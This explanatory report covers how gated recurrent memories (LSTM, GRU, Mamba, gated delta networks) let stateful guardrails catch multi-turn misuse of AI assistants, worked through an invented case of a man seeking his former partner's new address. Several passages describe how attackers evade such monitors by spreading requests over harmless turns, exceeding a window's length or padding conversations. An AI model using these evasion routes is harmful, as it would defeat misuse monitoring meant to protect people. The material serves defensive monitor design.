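# How gated conversation memories retain, down-weight or forget evidence of misuse

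## Why does a conversation monitor need a memory that can forget?

A conversation monitor is a program that scores a conversation between a user and an AI assistant for signs of misuse while it is still going on. Companies run these monitors, also called guardrails, alongside assistants built on large language models. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), describes a guardrail as a layer outside the model that checks the user's message or the model's pending answer, then either lets the text through or replaces it with a stock refusal.

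A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply. A stateless monitor scores each turn on its own, while a stateful monitor carries information forward from earlier turns. Most guardrails for language models are stateless, according to *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026). A stateless guardrail works well enough on openly harmful requests but fails against a multi-turn attack, in which the user spreads a harmful request over turns that each look harmless.

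An invented eight-turn conversation shows the difficulty. A man asks for a leek soup recipe. In the second turn, he mentions that his former partner has moved to another town and has asked him not to contact her. Over the next five turns, he asks how long leeks keep in the fridge, grumbles about a football result, discusses a film for the evening, asks whether it has subtitles, and jokes about burnt toast. In the eighth turn, he asks how to find the new address of someone who has recently moved.

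Turn eight is an ordinary question, since people look up addresses to send wedding invitations, and turn two is a sad remark that contains no request. Only the two together give an assistant reason to hold back, and a stateless monitor never processes them together. Lowering the alarm threshold doesn't solve this, because a monitor strict enough to stop turn eight would also stop everyone who needs an address for an invitation.

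Mishra and colleagues turn this into a definition with three conditions. The conversation is harmful as a whole, every turn scores below the per-turn threshold, and some score that also uses the history crosses its own threshold. Taken literally, the last condition is weak, since a score that flags everything would meet it. It is harder to find a history-based score that crosses its threshold for these conversations but stays below it for the man with the invitations. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *One Turn Too Late* that an identical run of innocent-looking questions can come from a curious user or an attacker. They add that the same questions do little harm if the assistant's replies stay general.

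### Three ways to carry the past

The most obvious remedy is to re-read the whole transcript after every turn. *TRACE* (2026) does this with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta whose original version scores individual messages. After each reply, the classifier receives the full conversation and an instruction to consider where the requests are heading. This keeps all the text, but a sentence that reveals misuse may still have little effect on the result when so much other text surrounds it. Measurements of how much transcript length hurts real monitors come later in this report.

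A monitor that re-reads the whole conversation after every turn reads one turn of text after the first turn, two after the second, and so on, for a total of n(n+1)/2 over n turns. That is 36 turns of text for an eight-turn conversation and 1,275 for a fifty-turn one. Kim (2026), in *Defensive M2S*, derives this sum for training a guardrail on every opening portion of a conversation, from the first turn to the whole, and it applies equally to the monitor.

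The growth can be even steeper inside the monitor. Most such classifiers are transformers, networks whose attention step compares every token (a word or piece of a word) with every other. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of 24 messages of 256 tokens each. Joined end to end, the messages contain 6,144 tokens and require about 37.7 million comparisons in every layer of the network. Processing each message separately would require one twenty-fourth as many comparisons.

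A transformer that reads strictly from left to right can reduce computation by storing its intermediate results and processing only the new text. However, the store grows with the conversation, and each new token still has to attend to all the earlier ones. Gu and Dao (2023) argue in *Mamba* that attention is both effective and inefficient because it does not compress the context at all.

A second remedy is to read only the last k turns. The work per turn then stays constant, and the total grows in proportion to the length of the conversation. But the monitor loses each turn entirely once it falls outside the window. With k = 5, the window at turn eight covers turns four to eight, which excludes both the leeks and the remark about the former partner. A window of seven would have caught the remark, but nobody could know that when setting k in advance. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026)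 point out in *DeepContext* that an attacker can spread the attack over more turns than the window covers.

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) slides a window along the user's messages and keeps the highest score from any position. A one-message window loses the context that a multi-turn attack builds up, but widening it mixes more harmless text into what the detector scores.

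The remaining approach replaces the transcript with a hidden state, a fixed-length list of numbers that the monitor updates after each turn. DeepContext, built by Albrethsen and colleagues, works this way. An encoder network converts the user's new message into a turn embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the message's safety-relevant features. A recurrent network, which feeds its own previous state back in as an input, then combines that embedding with the old hidden state to produce the new one. The hidden state has 2,048 numbers in each of three layers however long the conversation gets, so the work per turn and the storage both stay constant.

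*Where Should a Gate Look?* (Zattra, Baggio and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that a recurrent model can copy out its entire input only if its memory grows in proportion to the input's length. A monitor with a fixed-size memory therefore has to lose some detail once the conversation is long enough. That need not be a problem, since a monitor doesn't need a copy of the soup recipe, but it has to choose what to keep before it knows what will matter. A monitor that re-reads the transcript can discover at turn eight that turn two mattered, whereas one with a fixed-size memory has to store the remark at turn two, before anyone has asked about an address, and keep it through five unrelated turns.

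### A memory of one number

The smallest version of such a memory needs no network. Let every turn receive a suspicion score, and let the memory be a single number that the monitor updates like this:

new memory = keep factor × old memory + score of the new turn

Suppose small talk scores 0.05, because no scorer is perfectly accurate, and the remark in turn two and the question in turn eight score 0.40 each. The monitor raises an alarm when the memory goes above 0.80. These numbers are invented, but real systems that add up decaying scores use the same arithmetic.

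| Turn | Score | Keep 100% | Keep 95% | Keep 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 0.94 | 0.55 |

Six updates separate turn two from turn eight. With a keep factor of 70%, about 12% of the remark's signal remains after those updates (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12), and the monitor raises no alarm. With a keep factor of 95%, about 74% remains and the monitor raises an alarm. The fraction that remains is called the retention of the earlier signal, and it equals the product of all the keep factors in between.

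Suppose the man instead says in turn two that a wedding invitation to an old school friend has come back undelivered, and that turn scores 0.05 like the rest. Mishra and colleagues built their test set of 1,200 eight-turn conversations in the same way, giving the harmful ones harmless twins on the same topic. At turn eight, the man's harmless version scores 0.75 if the memory keeps everything, 0.69 at 95% retention and 0.51 at 70%, and none of these scores triggers the alarm. But the gap between the worrying conversation and its twin shrinks from 0.35 with full retention to 0.04 at 70%, where hardly any threshold would tell them apart.

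Conversations vary in length, and a memory that never forgets counts small talk as evidence. It would be the best choice if all conversations had the same length. A harmless chat that scores 0.05 per turn passes a total of 0.80 at turn 17 if nothing fades. If the memory keeps 95% of its total each turn, the chat passes 0.80 at turn 32. At 70%, the total levels off near 0.17. A keep factor high enough to preserve the early remark also lets small talk add up, and lowering it enough to prevent that erases the remark.

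No single constant solves this problem, because it would apply equally to the remark and the burnt toast. A gate can do better because the model recomputes it at each step. It is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that scales how much of the old memory stays or how much of the new input goes in. Zattra and colleagues describe it as the balance between retaining the previous state and incorporating the current input. The fixed 95% above is a gate whose value never changes. The next section gives the equations by which a network learns to adjust that value.

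In hindsight, the ideal settings for the invented conversation are clear. The memory should take in the remark about the former partner at nearly full strength and retain nearly 100% of it per turn until the conversation ends or a later turn changes its meaning, for example by revealing that the two have since made up. The bad temper over the football might affect the reading of the next message or two, but should then fade. The leeks, film, subtitles and toast should never enter the memory. A single number cannot track "her wishes about contact" separately from "his mood", which is one reason to use a hidden state with many coordinates, each of which can have its own gate.

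Forgetting within a conversation is easy to confuse with catastrophic forgetting, which is the damage that further training does to what a network had learned before. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) lists large language models among the networks that suffer from it. Further training changes the network's weights, which affects every later conversation. Forgetting within a conversation changes only the hidden state, and a new conversation can begin with a fresh one. Albrethsen and colleagues address both kinds of forgetting. They limit training to one pass over the data, partly to avoid catastrophic forgetting of "broader safety principles", and they give their monitor a gate that drops old context on purpose.

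### Counting a monitor's mistakes

Whether a given amount of forgetting is too much shows up in a monitor's errors. Take 1,000 conversations, of which 100 are attacks.

| | Monitor flags it | Monitor lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the monitor flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are attacks, here 80 of 125, or 64%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.71. The false positive rate is the share of benign conversations that the monitor flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%.

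Changing the threshold usually raises either recall or precision and lowers the other. Google's machine-learning course advises favouring recall where a miss is more harmful than a false alarm. In a misuse monitor, both errors do harm, and their relative harm depends on what the assistant could reveal.

Precision and F1 also depend on how common attacks are, so scores from a test set can mislead when applied to a live service. Albrethsen and colleagues test on 210 attacks and 800 benign conversations, so about one in five is an attack. Suppose a service sees 10 attacks in 10,000 conversations and runs the monitor from the table, with the same recall and false positive rate. It catches 8 attacks and flags about 500 benign conversations. Because attacks are rarer, precision falls from 64% to under 2%, and F1 from 0.71 to 0.03.

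The false positive rate also depends on whether it is counted per turn or per conversation. Wang and colleagues define it over benign queries. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of benign turns will, if its errors are independent, flag about 18% of benign twenty-turn conversations. A stateful monitor's errors are not independent, because one bad update can stay in the memory and affect later turns.

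None of the four measures records when the monitor raised the alarm. Shen and colleagues treat timing as the central problem because a monitor that blocks too early refuses a conversation that is still harmless, while one that blocks a turn too late acts after the assistant has given the answer.

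## How does a gate in a recurrent network decide what stays?

A gated recurrent network computes a new keep factor at every turn for each number in its memory, rather than applying one fixed factor. The gates fix faults in the ungated network, so the equations are easier to understand after looking at that network first.

### The plain recurrent network

Let x_t be the list of numbers that represents turn t, and h_t the hidden state after that turn. A plain recurrent network computes

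```
h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_(t-1) + b)
```

W and U are tables of weights, b is a list of constants called biases, and tanh squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1. Training sets W, U and b, which then stay the same for every turn. The equation has no term that copies an old number forward unchanged, so information from the remark in turn two reaches turn eight only if it survives six rounds of mixing and squeezing.

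Training such a network to preserve the remark is also hard. The training procedure compares the output with the right answer, works backwards through the turns to calculate how much each step contributed to the error (the gradient), and adjusts the weights accordingly. At each step back, the calculation multiplies the error by a weight and by the slope of the squeezing function.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, analysed the logistic sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Its slope never exceeds 0.25, so a sigmoid unit that feeds back into itself with a weight of 2 passes back at most half of the error per step. At most 1/64 of the error is left after six steps, and less than one part in a quadrillion after fifty. If the product of weight and slope stays above 1, the error grows exponentially.

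Growing gradients are the easier problem, according to *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures* (Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2015), because the training program can shrink any gradient above a set size. Fading gradients are harder to treat because the gradient as a whole doesn't look small. The part for recent steps stays large, while the part for distant steps shrinks to almost nothing. A monitor with this fault would soon learn to react to the latest message but would learn very little about turn two.

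### The LSTM

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber began their fix with a memory cell, a unit that feeds its value back into itself with a weight of exactly 1 and without squeezing it into a smaller range. Stored values therefore pass forward, and errors pass back, without changing. They called this loop the constant error carousel.

The loop has a weakness when it stands alone. One fixed incoming weight has to let relevant inputs in and keep irrelevant ones out, and training pulls that weight in both directions. A similar conflict affects the outgoing weight. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber therefore added an input gate, which scales what enters the cell, and an output gate, which scales what the rest of the network receives from it. With s_t for the cell's content, i_t for the input gate and c_t for the candidate (the new content on offer), the 1997 update is

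```
s_t = s_(t-1) + i_t c_t
```

This network, the LSTM (long short-term memory), learned to bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps in artificial tasks. But its cell has no way to discard what it has stored. Suppose small talk adds 0.05 to the cell each turn, and the network reads the cell through tanh. After 60 turns the cell holds 3.0 and the reading is 0.995. A suspicious turn that adds 0.4 then raises the reading only to 0.998, whereas in an empty cell it would raise it from 0 to 0.38.

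Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000), in *Learning to Forget*, found that the original LSTM failed on continual versions of standard test problems, in which the input runs on without marked endings. After they added a forget gate, the LSTM solved these versions easily. A conversation monitor can start each conversation with an empty memory, but topics within a conversation also have no marked endings.

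With the forget gate, the LSTM has six equations:

```
f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_(t-1) + b_f)       forget gate
i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i h_(t-1) + b_i)       input gate
o_t = σ(W_o x_t + U_o h_(t-1) + b_o)       output gate
c_t = tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_(t-1) + b_c)    candidate
s_t = f_t ⊙ s_(t-1) + i_t ⊙ c_t            cell
h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(s_t)                      hidden state
```

The symbol σ is the logistic sigmoid, so every gate lies between 0 and 1. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists coordinate by coordinate. Each gate has its own weights and biases, as does the candidate. Despite its name, the forget gate f gives the share of the old value that the cell keeps, so f = 1 means no forgetting. Here c means the candidate, although many texts use it for the cell.

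Jozefowicz and colleagues removed parts of the LSTM one at a time to see which mattered. Removing the forget gate greatly reduced performance on every problem except language modelling. The input gate was also important, but the output gate was not.

### The GRU

Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced a simpler unit, later named the gated recurrent unit or GRU. It has no separate cell and only two gates:

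```
z_t = σ(W_z x_t + U_z h_(t-1) + b_z)               update gate
r_t = σ(W_r x_t + U_r h_(t-1) + b_r)               reset gate
c_t = tanh(W_c x_t + U_c (r_t ⊙ h_(t-1)) + b_c)    candidate
h_t = (1 - z_t) ⊙ h_(t-1) + z_t ⊙ c_t              hidden state
```

The last line is a weighted average of the old value and the candidate. The update gate z_t is the write strength, the share of a coordinate that new content replaces, and 1 − z_t is the keep factor. An LSTM can keep all of the old value and add new content by setting f and i both to 1, but a GRU cannot, because anything it writes replaces an equal share of the old value. The section on how much the memory should forget discusses whether a GRU can still add up evidence.

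Gating made a large difference in Cho and colleagues' translation experiments, where they got no meaningful results from tanh units without gates. The GRU needs three sets of weights where the LSTM needs four, and Albrethsen and colleagues chose the GRU for their monitor, DeepContext, for its speed.

Sources differ on which way round z goes. Cho and colleagues multiply the old state by z and the candidate by 1 − z, as do Jozefowicz and colleagues. In their notation z = 0.95 describes a long memory, while in the notation used here it describes a memory that loses 95% of its content in one turn. The two versions can represent the same networks, since flipping the sign of the gate's weights and bias turns z into 1 − z. But a starting bias chosen to give a long memory in one convention will give a short one if copied unchanged into the other.

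### One coordinate over ten turns

Suppose a suspicious turn leaves one coordinate of a GRU's state at 0.8. Ten benign turns follow, each with a candidate of 0 for that coordinate. By the last equation, each of these turns multiplies the coordinate by 1 − z, so after n turns it holds 0.8 × (1 − z)ⁿ.

| Benign turns since the write | z = 0.05 | z = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
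| 2 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

The half-life is the number of turns after which half the signal is left. Setting (1 − z)ⁿ = 0.5 and taking logarithms gives

```
half-life = ln(0.5) / ln(1 - z)
```

The memory's half-life is about 13.5 turns for z = 0.05 and 1.9 turns for z = 0.3. For small z, it is close to 0.69/z, so halving the write strength z roughly doubles the half-life.

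A gate fixed at 0.05 could not have stored the 0.8 in a single turn. The candidate cannot exceed 1, so one turn would have added at most 0.05 to an empty coordinate, and passing 0.8 would take 32 turns even with the candidate at its maximum every time. To store the suspicious turn at once, the gate has to open to at least 0.8, then close again for the small talk. If it opens to 0.9 on just one of the ten benign turns and stays at 0.05 on the other nine, the coordinate ends at 0.05 instead of 0.48.

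The half-life also depends on the assumption that benign turns produce a candidate of 0. If the candidate equals the stored value, the coordinate doesn't fade at all, whatever the value of z. With a candidate of −0.5 and z = 0.3, the coordinate drops from 0.8 to 0.41 in a single turn. The half-life therefore describes only the part of the memory that the network carries over, and a trained GRU can also renew or cancel a signal through its candidate.

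### What the reset gate adds

The update gate controls how much of the candidate goes into a coordinate. The reset gate acts earlier and controls how much of the old memory goes into the candidate. When the reset gate is near 0, the candidate depends on the current input alone, as Cho and colleagues explain.

Two coordinates from the invented conversation show why this is useful. Coordinate A stores the former partner's wish for no contact as 0.8. Coordinate B describes how worrying the current message is, so its update gate has to open at every turn. The network has learned a weight of 2 from A to B's candidate, because the wish for no contact makes a later question about an address more worrying. The address question itself contributes 0.2. With A's reset gate at 1, B's candidate is tanh(0.2 + 2 × 0.8) = 0.95, compared with 0.20 without the stored wish.

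The same weight gives the wrong result for the joke about burnt toast. The joke contributes −0.5, which should give a candidate of −0.46. With the reset gate still at 1, the stored wish adds 1.6, so the candidate becomes tanh(−0.5 + 1.6) = 0.80, which makes the joke look worrying.

The update gate can't correct this. Closing it on B would leave B describing the previous message, and opening it on A would erase the wish. Setting the reset gate on A to 0 for that one turn keeps the wish in memory but out of B's candidate, and the reset gate can open again at turn eight. An LSTM's output gate can similarly block a cell's content from reaching the rest of the network without deleting it.

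### How training sets the gates

Training adjusts the gate's weights according to the monitor's mistakes, without labels for which turns matter. If z rises slightly on some turn, the hidden state changes in proportion to c_t − h_(t-1), the difference between the candidate and the value the coordinate already held.

Suppose that on a benign turn the coordinate holds 0.5 and the candidate is 0. Raising z by 0.01 lowers the coordinate by 0.005. If the conversation turns out to be an attack that the monitor missed, and a higher value in this coordinate would have exposed it, training lowers z for similar turns. If the conversation was harmless and the leftover 0.5 helped cause a false alarm, training raises z. Where the candidate equals the stored value, z has no effect, so training doesn't adjust it. The final setting is a compromise between missed attacks and false alarms in the training data.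 If long stretches of small talk rarely precede attacks in that data, the monitor gets little training to retain evidence through such stretches.

This correction first has to reach the turn in question. Along the direct route through the memory, each turn multiplies the error by its keep factor, 1 − z_t, the same factor that fades the signal on its way forward. In the ten-turn example, an error after the last benign turn reaches the suspicious turn at 60% strength with z = 0.05, but at under 3% with z = 0.3. If the memory loses evidence early on, it is therefore also harder to train it to keep that evidence. The error can also travel back through the gates and the candidate, which read the old state too, but these routes pass through the same kind of weights and slopes that cause fading in a plain network.

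The LSTM's gradient cannot vanish in the 1997 cell, where every step adds to the state. Once a forget gate scales the state, the gradient can vanish unless the gate stays close to 1. Jozefowicz and colleagues write that the gradient "cannot vanish", but they go on to show this exception with a forget gate of 0.5.

Gates are also hard to train near either end of their range, a problem called saturation. Training multiplies every correction to a gate by the slope of the sigmoid, which is z(1 − z) at gate value z. This slope is 0.25 at z = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at z = 0.01. A coordinate needs a gate near 0.01 to hold a remark over a hundred turns, and corrections there are about 25 times weaker than in the middle of the range. A nearly closed gate also slows learning about what to write, because the error that reaches the candidate is multiplied by z. If early training nearly closes the gate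 to some kind of message, later examples in which such a message matters will reopen it only slowly.

### Where the gates start

The starting values of the gates matter because early forgetting slows learning. Jozefowicz and colleagues report that most applications of LSTMs began with small random weights and no special bias. A forget gate then starts near σ(0) = 0.5, which gives the stored signal a half-life of one step. The simplest remedy is to give the gate a positive bias at the start, an idea that goes back to Gers and colleagues' work on the forget gate. The table shows how much of a signal is left if the gate stays at its starting value.

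| Forget-gate bias | Keep factor | Left after 6 turns | Left after 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2% | under 0.001% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 15% | under 0.001% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 47% | 0.2% |
| 2.94 | 0.95 | 74% | 8% |
| 4.60 | 0.99 | 94% | 61% |

Jozefowicz and colleagues searched more than ten thousand recurrent designs for one that would beat the LSTM and the GRU. They found a few that beat both on some tasks. But adding a bias of 1 to the forget gate brought the ordinary LSTM nearly level with the GRU, so some of the LSTM's apparent inferiority had come from its starting values.

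Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, derive the right bias from the length of memory that a task needs. They begin with a fault of the plain network: it can fail at a task it would otherwise learn if someone merely inserts a fixed number of blanks between the inputs. A network that is to run more slowly should move only a fraction α of the way towards its new value at each step:

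```
h_t = α tanh(W x_t + U h_(t-1) + b) + (1 - α) h_(t-1)
```

A constant α is enough if the input slows down evenly. If the pace varies, α has to vary too, and the network has to compute it from the input. This gives the GRU's update with α in place of z, but without the reset gate. Tallec and Ollivier call 1/α the forgetting time, which is roughly the number of steps until 37% of a signal is left. For z = 0.05, the forgetting time is 20 turns.

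One experiment tested the idea on a task whose only difficulty was that the input was stretched in time. Networks of 64 units had to output the previous character of a random sequence that had been stretched by repeating characters or inserting blanks. Networks with a constant, learned α solved the task perfectly when every character was stretched by the same amount, but not when the amount varied at random. Networks with a learned gate solved both versions perfectly.

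Small talk between two telling messages stretches a conversation similarly, so the result supports using a gate rather than a fixed decay. But even on the original task, the accuracy of networks trained on stretches of up to 50 fell from 100% to around 75% on stretches ten times as long. An attacker who pads a conversation far beyond anything in the training data may benefit from a similar decline, although repeated characters differ greatly from real small talk.

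The protection also applies only to input that slows down. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) explains that a network cannot handle input that speeds up so much that changes fall between its steps, because it never receives that information. For a monitor that updates once per turn, the comparable case is a long message that contains several developments. A gate cannot recover a development that the encoder loses when it condenses the message.

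Tallec and Ollivier derive a rule called chrono initialisation from the forgetting time. For each coordinate of a GRU, the designer draws a time T at random between the shortest and longest expected memory and sets the update gate's bias to −ln(T − 1), so that z starts near 1/T. With T = 20, the bias is −2.94 and z starts at 0.05. In an LSTM, the forget gate's bias is ln(T − 1) and the input gate's is −ln(T − 1). *A Random-Matrix Criterion for Initializing Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the LSTM therefore starts with the balance between keeping and writing that the GRU has by construction. Training can then change that balance in the LSTM.

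The gains from chrono initialisation depend on how far back the network has to remember. On a synthetic task that required adding two marked numbers from a sequence of 750, an LSTM with chrono initialisation learned seven times faster than one with a forget-gate bias of 1. Chrono initialisation also did far better when the network had to reproduce ten characters after a delay of 500 or 2,000 steps. But the two were almost equal at predicting the next character of Wikipedia text, scoring 1.37 and 1.38 on a compression measure where lower is better. Tallec and Ollivier suspect that short-range connections dominate that task.

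A monitor that updates once per turn may be closer to the Wikipedia case than to the synthetic ones. The attacks in Albrethsen and colleagues' test set have a median length of 7 turns and a maximum of 49. If the same monitor updated after every token, and each message had 256 tokens, turn two and turn eight would be 1,536 updates apart. Keeping 74% of a signal over that many updates would require a keep factor of about 0.9998 per update, and a bias of 1 or 2 would not help.

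*Improving the Gating Mechanism of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) also reports that chrono initialisation severely over-emphasises long memories unless the designer chooses the maximum forgetting time carefully. It notes that Tallec and Ollivier used a different maximum for each task, from 8 to 2,000. If a designer sets the maximum at 50 turns to cover the 49-turn attack, half of the coordinates start with forgetting times above 26 turns and only about 6% with times under 5, although half of the attacks last 7 turns or fewer.

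The 2019 paper recommends spreading the starting gate values evenly between 0 and 1 when nothing is known about the task. By the same arithmetic, about 80% of the coordinates would start with forgetting times under 5 turns and 4% with times above 26. An even spread looks like the more sensible start for a monitor that has to catch mostly short attacks and a few long ones, though the comparison comes from general sequence tasks, not conversations.

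### Fast and slow coordinates

Drawing a separate T for each coordinate makes sense because each coordinate has its own gate. In the GRU's equations, z_t has one entry for each coordinate of the hidden state, and each entry has its own row of weights and bias. Cho and colleagues expected the units to specialise as a result. Units that track short-range patterns would often use their reset gates, and units that track long-range ones would mostly keep their old values.

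In the invented conversation, suppose turn two writes 0.8 into a coordinate for the former partner's wish, whose gate then settles at 0.01. Turn four, with the grumble about football, writes 0.8 into a coordinate for the man's temper, whose gate settles at 0.5. If the candidate values at later turns are 0, the temper coordinate falls to 0.40 at turn five and 0.20 at turn six. By turn eight, when the man asks for the address, the temper coordinate has fallen to 0.05, while the wish coordinate is still 0.75.

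In practice, a trained GRU may spread the wish over hundreds of coordinates, some fast and some slow, so that part of it fades within a few turns while the rest persists. The weights in U also pass signals between coordinates, so a signal can last longer than the gate of its original coordinate would allow. The gate is still the best single guide to how long a memory lasts. *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026) reviews two mathematical analyses of LSTMs under more general conditions than Tallec and Ollivier's, and in both the forget gate remains the main control on the network's timescale.

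## How do state-space models choose what to keep?

A state-space model is a recurrent network whose memory fades according to an equation for continuous decay. Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Technologies on Effectiveness and Efficiency*, trace the equation to control theory, where engineers used it to describe circuits and moving objects. For one coordinate of memory it reads

```
h'(t) = A h(t) + B x(t)
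```

Here h'(t) is the rate at which the memory h changes, x is the input, and B scales the input. A is negative, so without input the memory shrinks at a rate proportional to its size. With A = −1, 37% of a stored value is left after one unit of time and 14% after two.

### A step size that acts as a gate

Text comes in separate tokens, so the model needs a rule for how much time passes at each one. This amount is the step size, Δ. Solving the equation over one step gives

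```
h_t = exp(Δ A) h_(t-1) + input term
```

The keep factor is the exponential exp(ΔA), where Δ is the step size. With A = −1, a step of 0.01 keeps 99% of the memory and a step of 3 keeps 5%. Lv and colleagues also list a simpler rule, Euler's method, whose keep factor is 1 + ΔA. The two rules nearly agree for small steps, but while the exponential stays between 0 and 1 for every positive step, Euler's method gives −2 at Δ = 3, which would reverse the sign of a stored value and double its size.

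Earlier state-space models used the same Δ for every token, which amounts to the fixed keep factor from the one-number memory. In Mamba, Gu and Dao let the current token set both Δ and B, and they call the result a selective state-space model. The network computes a number u_t from the token and passes it through the softplus function, which makes any number positive:

```
Δ_t = softplus(u_t) = ln(1 + exp(u_t))
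```

The input term follows from the assumption that the input stays constant during the step, a rule called zero-order hold. It equals (exp(ΔA) − 1)/A × B x_t. With A = −1 and B = 1, the full update becomes

```
h_t = exp(-Δ_t) h_(t-1) + (1 - exp(-Δ_t)) x_t
```

Substituting the softplus formula turns exp(−Δ_t) into 1/(1 + exp(u_t)), which is the same as 1 − σ(u_t). Writing g_t for σ(u_t) gives

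```
h_t = (1 - g_t) h_(t-1) + g_t x_t
```

This equation has the same form as the last line of the GRU, with g_t as the write strength and the input as the candidate. A step of 0.01 gives a write strength of 0.01, and a step of 3 gives 0.95. Here the gate and candidate depend only on the input, while the GRU also uses the old state to compute them.

The match is exact for the published equation but not for the released code. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code for Mamba and Mamba-2 uses Δ_t B_t x_t as the input term. The difference is negligible at Δ = 0.01, where the code writes 0.01 of the input instead of 0.00995, but large at Δ = 3, where it writes three times the input instead of 95% of it. The network can learn to compensate through B. It can also use B to add a large share of the input while forgetting very little, which a GRU cannot do. For example,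 with Δ = 0.01 and B = 80, the code adds 0.8 of the input and still keeps 99% of the old value.

Gu and Dao tested selection on a copying task in which the tokens to remember lie at random positions among irrelevant ones. A network with fixed state-space parameters reached 18.3% accuracy, while one with selective parameters reached 97.0%. Adding gates elsewhere in the network, where they couldn't change what the memory kept from one token to the next, raised the fixed version's accuracy to only about 57%.

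### Counting in tokens

DeepContext, the GRU monitor from the earlier sections, updates its memory once per turn, while state-space language models usually update theirs once per token. Even a high keep factor can therefore erase a remark within one message. The table assumes A = −1, a constant step size and turns of 400 tokens.

| Step size Δ | Kept per token | Kept after 1 turn | Kept after 6 turns | Half-life in turns |
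|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.5% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 2% | under 0.001% | 0.2 |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 67% | 9% | 1.7 |
| 0.00013 | 99.99% | 95% | 73% | 13 |

The token-level model needs a step size near 0.00013 to match the 13.5-turn half-life of a GRU with a write strength of 0.05. Gu and Dao initially set step sizes between 0.001 and 0.1 and set A to −1, −2, −3 and so on for successive coordinates. The slowest coordinates therefore start with a half-life of about 690 tokens, or less than two turns, though training can lengthen it.

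A selective model can vary its step size from token to token. With A = −1, the share of memory that remains after a message is exp(−S), where S is the sum of the step sizes over all its tokens. To keep 95%, S must be at most about 0.05. A single token with a step of 0.05 reaches that limit, and a single token with a step of 3 removes 95% of the memory. To keep the remark about the former partner through the messages about leeks and football, the model must use a step size close to zero on nearly every word of both.

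Gu and Dao show that a gate can select what to keep in a simple setting. They trained a two-layer Mamba on sequences of 256 tokens to recall which token had followed a given one earlier. It still made no errors on sequences of more than a million tokens, while no other method they tried worked beyond twice the training length. However, the task had a vocabulary of only 16 tokens. In conversation, small talk uses the same words as worrying messages, so it is much harder for the network to learn which words it can ignore.

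A monitor can avoid the problem by applying the state-space update once per turn, to an embedding of the whole message. A step size of about 0.05 then gives the 13.5-turn half-life. As with DeepContext, the memory depends on what the encoder preserves.

### Training on all tokens at once

Reading only the input makes a gate faster to train. A GRU cannot compute its gates for token 400 until it has the state after token 399. Mamba can compute every keep factor a_t and every written amount b_t at the same time, because none of them depends on the state. What remains is a chain of simple steps, h_t = a_t h_(t-1) + b_t, and two neighbouring steps combine into one of the same form:

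```
h_2 = (a_2 a_1) h_0 + (a_2 b_1 + b_2)
```

For example, suppose the first step keeps 0.9 of the state and adds 0.5, and the second keeps 0.8 of the result and adds 0.1. Together they keep 0.72 of the original state and add 0.5. A graphics processor can combine all neighbouring pairs of steps at once, then repeatedly combine the results in pairs. Nine rounds are enough to compute the state after 400 tokens, whereas a GRU needs 400 sequential steps. Gu and Dao use a version of this method, called a parallel scan, that also computes all the states in between.

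The disadvantage is that a single layer's gate can't adjust to what that layer has already stored. A question about an address gets the same write strength whether or not the layer's memory contains the former partner's wish.

### Fading everything or replacing one item

*Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) introduced Mamba-2, whose core layer runs two to eight times faster than Mamba's. Lahoti and colleagues explain that Mamba-2 uses a single value of A for a whole block of memory, so everything in the block fades at the same rate. In Mamba, each coordinate has its own A, so two coordinates can fade at different rates during the same token.

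Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, describe this block as a table S that links keys to values. A key is a list of numbers that works as an address, and the value is the content stored there. To read an item, the model multiplies S by its key. In this notation Mamba-2's update is

```
S_t = α_t S_(t-1) + v_t k_t^T
```

The keep factor α_t multiplies the entire table, so the model cannot forget one item without forgetting all of them equally. Yang and colleagues add targeted erasure through the gated delta rule:

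```
S_t = α_t S_(t-1) (I - β_t k_t k_t^T) + β_t v_t k_t^T
```

Multiplying S by the identity matrix I leaves S unchanged, and each key has length 1. The term in brackets removes a share β_t of what the table holds at address k_t, and the last term adds the same share of the new value there. Reading that address afterwards gives (1 − β_t) α_t × old value + β_t × new value. With α_t = 1, this is the GRU's weighted average applied to a single address.

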